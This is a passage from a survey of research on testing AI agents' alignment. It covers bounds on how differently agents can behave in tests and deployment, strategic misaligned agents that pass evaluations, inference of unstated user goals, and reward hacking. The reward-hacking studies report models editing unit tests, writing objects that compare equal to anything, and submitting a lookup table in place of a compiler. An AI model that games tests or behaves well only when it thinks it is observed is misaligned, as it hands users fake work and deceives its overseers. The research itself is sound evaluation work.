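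The same paper also gives a limit on how differently an agent can behave in tests and in deployment. Being in one or the other can affect the agent's actions only through what it observes. If the two are equally likely, and the agent's observations carry information I (measured using natural logarithms) about which one it is in, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I).

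For example, suppose an agent receives a signal that correctly indicates "test" or "deployment" 55% of the time. This makes I about 0.005 and the limit 10 percentage points. If each run counts as one action and 300 clean runs put the failure rate in tests below 1%, the rate in deployment should be below about 11%. If the signal is right 95% of the time, the limit rises to 99 points, which is too high to be useful. A tester can therefore get a tighter bound on the deployment failure rate from the same number of runs by making tests harder to recognise.

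### Programs that agree on every tested input

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

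Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program M that deletes nothing, someone could write a new program that runs M and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if M finishes, so the checker would reveal whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

A tester who only runs the program faces a simpler obstacle, because any test covers finitely many inputs. A programmer who knows which inputs will be tested can write one program that behaves well on all inputs and another that behaves well only on the tested ones. The two get identical results, so a tester who approves the first must approve the second. Testing more inputs over time doesn't help if the program can change too. Suppose the tester tries inputs 0 to t at stage t, and the program at that stage behaves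 well on those inputs and badly from t + 1 onwards. Then the program passes at every stage despite always being faulty. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any such schedule of tests, some sequence of programs defeats it, as long as the tester approves programs that make no mistakes on the inputs tried.

This construction relies on the programmer knowing the inputs in advance. If the tester draws them at random from a large set after the programmer has finished, the second program will almost certainly fail. The 3/n bound then applies to inputs drawn in the same way, but it still doesn't prove how a program will behave on all of them.

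Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle settle the question for any single finite system. In practice there are too many cases to check. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Checking a network's structure instead of its outputs can also be hard. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, but adds that such results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to check.

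Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always decide whether a safe system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing. This goes further than the proof, which rules out a single method that works for every system but doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. For example, a backup program that rewords its success message every night never stops changing, yet it could be easy to prove that it never deletes a file.

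Both papers are preprints, but the central argument of each is short enough to check by hand. They show that a clean test record cannot prove good behaviour in general. Whether a particular agent with a clean record probably misbehaves is a separate question, as Gumbau Mezquita explicitly notes. In the Bayesian example, the answer depends on the 10% prior, which does not come from a theorem. Someone could easily write a program that behaves well only on the tester's inputs, but training would be unlikely to produce one by accident. An agent that has learned to recognise tests is more plausible, because tests often share features that real jobs lack. Experiments are needed to find out how common such agents are.

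### Short tests for agents with a known structure

These impossibility results allow the agent to be almost any program. A tester who can assume more about the agent may need only a few questions. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares such a test to a driving test a person could give to any robot. The paper assumes the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best under its own reward function. It also assumes this function is a weighted sum of features the person knows, such as the number of intact backups.

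Suppose a robot can make a backup (which also triggers a success message), print the message without making a backup, or do nothing. The robot values an intact backup at w₁ and the message at w₂, while its owner cares only about backups. The robot prefers making a backup to printing only the message if w₁ > 0, and to doing nothing if w₁ + w₂ > 0. Two questions about its preferences are therefore enough to determine whether it will make the backup.

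In larger problems, each comparison between a good action and a worse one gives another inequality of this kind. The tester can shorten the test by dropping any inequalities that follow from the others, and can use the same test for every robot. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot with no preferences (w₁ = w₂ = 0) would satisfy w₁ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, but might do anything.

A robot can pass an alignment test in the environment the tester had in mind and still have a different goal from its owner's. Brown and colleagues call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the person. Suppose the owner wants backups, and each backup triggers a printed message. A robot that values a backup at 1 and a message at 5 passes the test, because it always makes the backup. But if a software update stops backups from triggering the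 message, and the robot has time for only one of the two, it will print the message.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify a robot's alignment exactly by asking for its weights, its rewards in particular states, its estimates of long-term value or its preferences between trajectories. The tester cannot do so by asking only which action the robot would take, since a robot that chooses at random, for example, could give the right answer every time by chance. They also report that a tester who can design the environments can verify alignment across an infinite family of them by observing the robot's policy in only two. Checking a reward in this way takes a fixed number of questions, whereas the number needed to learn an unknown reward grows with the precision required.

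All this requires the robot to answer truthfully. An agent that wants to pass could work out the owner's preferences and report those instead of its own. The list of features also has to be complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares about something not on the list, such as whether anyone is watching. This rules out the conditional agents in the earlier examples. As when we infer human goals from behaviour, the evidence is conclusive only if we assume how the agent turns goals into actions.

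### Tests that an agent cannot recognise or remember

A tester who can't trust the agent's answers may still be able to control what it sees and remembers, for example by running many copies of an AI system or resetting it after each test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what this control achieves. In the paper's model, the agent takes N tests that look exactly like deployment, and remembers none of them. In each test and in deployment, it can take a good action or a bad one. A misaligned agent gets R for a bad action in deployment and loses 1 for a good one. It gets 0 if the tester doesn't deploy it, and its actions in tests don't directly affect its payoff.

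If the agent knew which runs were tests, it would behave well in those and badly afterwards, and the tests would be worthless. Since it can't tell, it has to choose one probability p of behaving well and use it every time. If the tester deploys it only after N good actions, it can expect

pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p].

The first factor is its chance of deployment, and the second is what it expects to gain once there. The best choice is p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R = 9 and a prior of 10% that the agent is misaligned, this gives

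| Tests | Chance of a good action each time | Chance of passing every test | Tester's belief after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.19% | 0.02% |

With more tests, the agent behaves better in each one, but the tester also gets more chances to catch it. Chen and colleagues show that the second effect always outweighs the first, which they call screening. The tests also have a disciplining effect, since a misaligned agent that passes 50 tests will still take the good action 88% of the time in deployment.

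A tester who gains enough from good actions can benefit from deploying a misaligned agent. With R = 9, the agent would accept deployment even if it had to behave well up to 90% of the time. If the tester commits to deploying any agent whose share of good actions reaches a threshold just below 90%, and runs enough tests, a misaligned agent will behave well almost 90% of the time. If a good action is worth 1 to the tester and a bad one −1, an agent known to be misaligned is then worth about 0.8. But the tester has to keep to the rule. If the agent expects the tester to deploy it whenever that seems worthwhile, it has no reason to behave so well, and the tester can do no better than deploying only aligned agents.

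Repeated testing can catch a misaligned agent even if the agent gets clues about whether it is in a test, as long as every clue it could see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. A misaligned agent must behave badly after at least one clue, because otherwise deployment would have negative value for it. That clue will eventually come up in a test, though this can take a long time. If the clue appears independently in 1% of tests and the agent then misbehaves 10% of the time, the tester needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. If some clue appears only in deployment, the agent can wait for it before misbehaving, so testing is no longer guaranteed to catch it.

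Whether the agent forgets earlier tests also affects what passing can prove. If it remembers them, the tester can still keep it unsure whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this works if the tester commits to the result of the draw, even if that means deploying the agent without any tests. Without that commitment, the tests are useless. A misaligned agent will behave well until the last point where the tester might deploy it, then misbehave because it knows this can't be another test, so a tester who reaches that point with a clean record has learned nothing.

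*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an agent that gets 10 for a bad action in deployment and 1 for a good one. If the agent always faces N tests before deployment, its best choice is to behave well with probability 10N / (9(N + 1)) for N up to nine. With nine or more tests, it behaves well every time, both in the tests and in deployment, so the tester never learns that it would rather misbehave.

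This result helps the tester only while the agent is uncertain whether it is being tested. An agent that has worked for the same company for months may find evidence that it is no longer in a test. Tewolde and colleagues also extend the model to several kinds of task and several rounds of deployment. They point out that an agent might behave well in one kind of task to get a chance to misbehave in another.

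### Whether behaviour settles the goal

An agent that behaves well because it might be in a test acts exactly like one that wants to behave well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measurement can establish whether a system is pursuing a goal. The paper criticises a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. By this definition, a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze would have the goal of reaching the cheese.

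One group of objections concerns what the mouse can do. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path looks like a successful search for the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard consider these problems technical and think better definitions could fix them, for instance by first measuring what the agent can do.

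They consider it harder to say which goal the mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now or to stop being hungry. A tester can separate some of these descriptions by swapping the cheese for other food, but a more detailed description can always be found that also fits the new results. When a second mouse is in the maze, the first may move away from the cheese because it can't smell well or because it is bluffing, and an observer has to model what each mouse thinks about the other. Rajcic and Søgaard raise related objections to finding goals in a system's internals. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

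A tester may not need to settle which description is right, because the choice makes no practical difference if every description that fits the evidence predicts acceptable behaviour in the situations that matter. The robot that valued messages at 5 and one that valued only backups had different goals, but either would have made the backup. The objection is more serious when a tester uses a goal to predict what an agent will do in a new situation, because descriptions whose predictions matched in every test may differ there. It also applies to the test devised by Brown and colleagues, which assumes that the robot has a reward function.

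Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. To judge safety, they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what the agents want. They acknowledge that people keep changing how they use AI agents, so a simulation that resembles deployment today may not later. A tester who follows their advice still has to show that the simulation is close enough to deployment, and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises the simulation.

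## Experiments on whether agents work out what users leave unsaid

In the theory of assistance, the agent usually has a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave. Real goals are too numerous to list, and nobody has an exact model of people, so only experiments can show how well agents infer what someone wants. Typically, researchers hide a goal from an agent, let it watch or question someone who knows the goal, and measure how much of the goal the agent achieves. In most of these experiments, a language model plays the person.

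### A building assistant in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, alongside an assistant that can't see the blueprint. They share a reward of 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake. They can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the design of the house from what the person builds.

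PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly failed at this. The best of four versions built only 7% of the house when paired with a simulated person. An assistant that knows nothing about the house gets most blocks wrong, so it first learns to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

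Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules, so it can work out where each move leads. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network that takes the history of the game and outputs

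- a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the person might take next;
- a first suggestion for the assistant's own action;
- an estimate of the reward still to come.

The first output is the assistant's belief about the goal. To plan, the program simulates one of its own actions, samples the person's action from the second output, and uses the belief to calculate the expected reward. It repeats this many times, trying promising actions more often. The assistant built 27% of the house. The simulated person placed or removed 158 blocks instead of 200, and the pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone. The trained assistant did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation while playing.

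An assistant that learns from a simulated person needs a realistic one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several kinds of simulation with them:

| Simulated person | House built after 5 minutes | Error in predicting people's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 96% | 12.23 |
| Plans to maximise reward | 97% | 6.85 |
| Imitates the recordings | 17% | 1.89 |
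| Imitates and plans | 44% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 42% | – |

The error is lower when a simulation assigns more probability to what people actually did. The two simulations based on reward alone built far too fast and predicted people badly. Assistants trained with them also did worst when paired with the other simulated people. The Boltzmann formula is convenient in theory, but it modeled human house-building poorly in this experiment.

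Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an AssistanceZero assistant that had trained with the last kind of simulation. Sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. People needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

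The study didn't include an assistant trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF is hard to apply here, because raters would have to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The participants also had a blueprint on the screen, so they always knew exactly what they wanted.

### Choosing between a question and an answer

A network can output a probability for every block in a house, but there is no ready-made list of what someone might mean by a sentence. REVOIR, a method that Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses a language model to write the list. One of the questions in the paper is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. At each turn, the method works as follows:

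1. The model writes up to five readings of the question. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and divides by the total to get a belief.
2. It drafts an answer based on this belief and scores the draft against each reading. The average score, weighted by the belief, is the value of answering now.
3. It writes five questions it could ask. For each question and each reading, it simulates the reply of a user who meant that reading, revises its belief, drafts a new answer and scores it. The weighted average is the value of the question.
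4. It subtracts the cost of the messages and asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now.

The scores in the first step stand in for the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A language model can also calculate the probability of a text directly, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid this because typos and text length often affect the result. The penalty in the last step depends on word limits that the user sets. It is zero for a message within the limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit.

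REVOIR also considers whether the user can correct a wrong answer. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the likeliest reading. Suppose it gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one 0, and any reply the user has to write cost 0.1. If the conversation ends with the answer, answering now is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct it, answering now is worth

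0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96,

and the agent should answer. A question always costs the user a reply, while a correction costs one only if the answer was wrong.

This argument works for trivia because a wrong answer does little harm. But an agent that deletes the wrong backups can't restore them after the user corrects it. REVOIR's formal model allows a penalty for wrong actions, but the question-answering experiment counted only words.

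In that experiment, the language model GPT-4o-mini played the user. It knew which meaning the user had in mind, replied to questions and, in one version of the test, corrected wrong answers. It also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, as the agent and no corrections allowed, the main results were

| Agent | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 |
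| Reasons briefly before each step (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Picks the best of 20 ReAct samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Sees the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR closed nearly half of the gap between answering immediately and answering with the reference answer in view. Picking from 20 samples did slightly better, but processed more than three times as much text. REVOIR had a clearer advantage in adapting to corrections. With word limits of 300 for the agent and 150 for the user, it asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct its answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, while the total number of questions and corrections rose for every other method.

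An agent can also cover several readings in one answer. When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor in the 1947 film, Claude Haiku 4.5 named both that actor and the one in the 1994 remake, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed four productions. When Gemini had more than minimal time to reason, its direct answers scored higher than the methods that asked questions. This strategy benefited from grading that didn't penalise long answers. It wouldn't work for an action such as a deletion, where the agent has to choose one reading.

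### Predicting and measuring the value of a question

The method by Dong and colleagues makes a similar calculation, but treats every action as final. It asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so that it can list the possible replies. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients;
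- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices;
- buying a product online after the researchers had removed details from the request.

To test whether the agent asked more questions when more was at stake, the experiment made the reward for a correct diagnosis ten times the reward for correctly identifying an animal. Across different penalties per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

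In the animal and disease tasks, the agent knows all the possibilities in advance, but REVOIR has to come up with them. If none of its five sentences describes what the user meant, none of its simulated replies will either, and it may undervalue the question that would have revealed the mistake. It can still revise the list after each actual reply from the user.

Both methods depend on a language model's prediction of how much a reply would help. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this instead. It runs the agent repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent has just asked a particular question, and in the others it has not. The agent then continues as it likes. The difference in average success is the value of the question to that agent. If the agent books the right flight in four of five runs after asking and in three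 of five otherwise, the estimate is 0.2.

A question can reveal a lot about a user and still have no value for the agent's decision. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help with the choice, but asking when they need to arrive might. The value also depends on how the agent uses the reply. An agent that ignores the reply gains nothing, and one that misinterprets it may do worse than if it hadn't asked. The usual formula for the value of information doesn't account for this, because it assumes the agent makes the best use of whatever it learns.

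Because training changes how an agent uses replies, CLEAT keeps collecting new pairs of runs. It uses them to train the agent and a separate program that predicts the value of each question. After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is positive. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the predictor early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked.

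With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings across four benchmarks, but its lead varied widely. On a travel task it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the best alternative and 27% for the untrained model. On a telecom support task it scored 24.9% and the best alternative scored 24.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

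Huang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method. On the travel task, it raised the untrained model's score from 27% to 49%, but on a game called Telepathy it lowered the score from 49% to 39%. These results are weak evidence about the original method, because it used much larger models and didn't need the hand-tuned threshold that Huang and colleagues added.

Huang and colleagues guided training towards the questions that revealed the most about the user. This helped in four of six settings but lowered scores on airline and telecom support by 3.3 and 2.0 points. They suggest that the agent may have spent too many of its limited turns on questions, though they didn't test this directly.

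### Requirements that nobody mentions

An agent could often discover an unstated requirement by inspecting its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents do so, using 205 scenarios built around actions from Apple's Shortcuts, a tool for automating tasks on an iPhone. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone and its apps from a written description. The agent sees the user's request and a description of the apps, but not the hidden rules or the grading checklist, and it can't ask the user questions.

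One of their examples shows the difference between a literal response and an intended one:

| | |
|---|---|
| Request | "Delete old documents to free up space" |
| Left unsaid | Keep documents from active projects and any without a backup |
| Literal response | Delete the largest old files |
| Intended response | Find out which old documents are still in use and which have backups, then delete only those that are backed up and no longer in use |
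| Possible check | The agent looked up the backup status before deleting anything |

Following the request literally may free more space, but it can destroy irreplaceable work. Other scenarios concern privacy, accessibility and everyday context. For example, someone who forwards an email thread to a new vendor probably wants internal comments about pricing removed first.

Scenarios typically have three to five checks, and an agent passes a scenario only if it satisfies all of them. An agent that satisfied each of four independent checks 83% of the time would therefore pass only about 47% of scenarios. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models tested, passing 48.3%.

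The scenarios are also harder than ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a system revise draft scenarios until a model failed them, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Such selection can lower scores a lot. For example, if every model passed 900 of 1,000 drafts and the researchers kept only the other 100, a model that passed 48% of those would have passed about 95% of all the drafts. The result therefore shows that leading models of that generation could miss requirements that another model found, but not how often they did so in ordinary use.

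### Simulated users and hidden checklists

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against people. Nine annotators read conversations and said whether the final answer would have satisfied them if they had asked the question. The annotators reached a verdict on 89 conversations and agreed with the simulated user on 72 of them, or 81%. But the annotators and the simulated user both accepted most answers, so they would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance.

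The simulated user and people disagreed mostly about bad answers. The simulated user rejected 18 answers, and people agreed with only 8 of those rejections. In six of the other cases, the answer looked fine to people but conflicted with the intended meaning they had been given. The simulated user was therefore better at noticing wrong answers than people were. Real users would leave some of those answers uncorrected, so the experiment may exaggerate how well an agent can rely on corrections.

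The simulated user was also unusually cooperative. It had instructions to reply in one sentence, using only the intended meaning. To make it less helpful, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had it answer one question in five with a remark such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still scored highest when its answer was final. But this user never gave a confident wrong reply, and it always had a settled intention. People sometimes discover what they want only after seeing the first attempt, or change their minds halfway through. Huang and colleagues note that they haven't tested CLEAT with real users or with goals that change.

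The Minecraft study offers some evidence that results with simulated people can carry over to real ones. A simulated person needed 245 block actions to build without an assistant, 241 with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant. Real people ranked the two assistants in the same order. However, the simulated person was based on recordings of people doing the same task, and most simulated users of language models are not.

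A hidden checklist is also only a proxy for what users want. In the deletion example, an agent that looks up the backup status and then ignores it would pass the check, while a careful agent that opens the backups and finds the files there might fail. Training on such a checklist could teach an agent to pass the check without protecting the documents. The requirements also reflect what the researchers think users expect. Two experts reviewed each scenario to remove the author's personal preferences, but they weren't the users whose documents were at risk.

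### Not asking, misreading replies and not acting on them

An agent can miss an unstated goal because it never asked, because it drew the wrong conclusion from a reply, or because it understood the goal and failed to act on it. A second experiment by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues helps to separate these. It uses ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares meals in a household described in text. The user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first, and the score is the share of preferences satisfied at the end. Every agent used the model Llama-3.1-70B:

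| Agent | Questions per task | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| REVOIR, judging whole sets of preferences | 2.0 | 33.0% |
| ReAct | 2.4 | 36.8% |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| REVOIR, judging each preference separately | 2.2 | 49.5% |
| Always asks | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences plus examples from other users | 2.0 | 56.0% |
| Knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

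The agent that knew the preferences scored about 37 points higher than the one that never asked, but it still missed more than a third. It had nothing left to infer, so those failures must come from planning or carrying out the task. Missing information therefore accounts for roughly half of the failures of the agent that never asked, and poor planning or execution accounts for the rest.

The agent that always asked scored 15 points below the one given the preferences, even after 22 questions, perhaps because it asked about the wrong things or made poor use of the replies. The first two versions of REVOIR in the table asked almost the same number of questions, but judging each preference separately raised the score by 16.5 points. That gain must come from better questions or better conclusions from the replies. Examples from other users added another 6.5 points, probably by giving the agent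 a better idea of what people tend to want.

These comparisons are approximate. The other agents' results come from the original ADAPT paper, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could also ask questions as they cooked.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead an agent to ask questions. In the question-answering experiment, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few at medium or higher reasoning levels. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other models and suggest that the models spend the extra reasoning on improving the answer rather than checking whether they have understood the question.

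Huang and colleagues' results show that recognising that a request is incomplete is easier than finding out what is missing. On one benchmark, the agent trained with CLEAT was right 84% of the time about whether an instruction needed clarification, but it recovered only 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another, it gave the right answer in 48% of tasks with missing information, but resolved every missing point in only 35%. Some of its right answers must therefore have come from conversations that left part of the request unresolved, which grading the answers alone would not reveal.

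## Experiments in which the measured target and the intended goal come apart

An agent may understand what a user wants and still do whatever earns the best score. Researchers test for this by building a case in which the action that earns the best score differs from the one that serves the intended goal, and then seeing which the agent takes.

A task in which the measured target and the intended goal agree gives no evidence about which one an agent wants. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to want intact backups or success messages. As long as the agent can get a message only by making a backup, both kinds of agent behave alike and the odds stay even. The tester then unplugs the backup disk but leaves the agent able to print the message itself. An agent that wants messages might print a false one 90% of the time, and an agent that wants backups might do it by mistake 5% of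 the time. A single false message would then raise the probability that the agent wants messages from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end next to a wall, so an agent that looked for the coin and an agent that just ran right earned the same reward. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

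Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. If the agent instead dies or gets stuck, that is a failure of capability. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin. The agent learned a proxy, reaching the end of the level, because nothing in the training levels required it to distinguish that from reaching the coin.

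An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so the test needs a baseline. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the position helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. The agent learned to go to the upper right corner, and it kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

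Moving the coin distinguishes the goal "get the coin" from "go right", but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as that the agent was looking for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "go right" over "go to the wall". In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the agent could not have learned from its training which they meant.

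### Tests that contradict the request

Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that compare its output with the expected output. Passing them is a proxy for doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test might require 5, or one test might require 4 and another 5. No correct program can pass, so every pass counted as a shortcut. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

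On 349 tasks adapted from real bug fixes, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On 103 programming puzzles with one wrong test, where it had no tools, it passed only 2.9%. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 wrote an object that compared as equal to any piece of text, and other programs checked for the test's inputs or counted how often the test had called them. All the models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

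Lack of skill can't explain these passes, because no correct program can pass. Models also took more shortcuts on tasks whose original versions were easier. Access to the tests mattered more. Hiding the tests cut shortcuts to almost zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from taking other shortcuts.

The wording of the request also had a large effect. On puzzles with contradictory tests, the loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A second version left out the request to pass, but GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still passed the tests more than 85% of the time. The strictest version told them to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape the code around it. GPT-5's rate then fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Wording mattered less on the bug-fixing tasks,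 where strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

In these experiments, an agent that followed the instruction to stop could not end the run. It got feedback and another turn after each failed attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a phrase that asked for human intervention and immediately ended the run. On the bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Ending a run early also leaves fewer chances to cheat, but this probably explains little of the fall, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average rate across all models only from 33% to 38%.

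GPT-5 therefore didn't consistently put passing tests ahead of following the specification. When it could report the problem, it avoided most of the shortcuts it would otherwise have taken. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, points out that *ImpossibleBench* didn't record these reports as a separate outcome, so the figures don't show how many of the other runs ended with a report and how many with an honest failure. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. This omission matters in practice because six of the 22 incidents in the same audit involved tasks that agents couldn't complete within their permitted limits.

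### Visible tests and hidden tests

Most programming requests are possible to fulfil, and an agent can still meet the tests without meeting the request. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a specification and a set of tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination, as the specification requires. The measure is the gap

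Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

In one task, the agent builds a database. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables and whether it can group rows, and a hidden test combines both in one query. One program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from the joined table.

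In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that only looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A separate search program that was directing Codex chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher. So even if an agent only occasionally produces a shortcut, a selection procedure based only on the score can pick it out.

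Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, reasoning that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But a gap can also appear because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly in 90% of cases, and its errors are independent. It would pass 90% of the tests of single features but only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the tests that combine three, leaving a gap of 17 points without any shortcut.

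The paper's own results suggest that lack of skill accounts for part of the gap. The inspected programs contained few deliberate exploits and many more features that didn't work together. Gaps were larger for weaker models and for larger tasks. The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though individual runs varied a lot around this trend.

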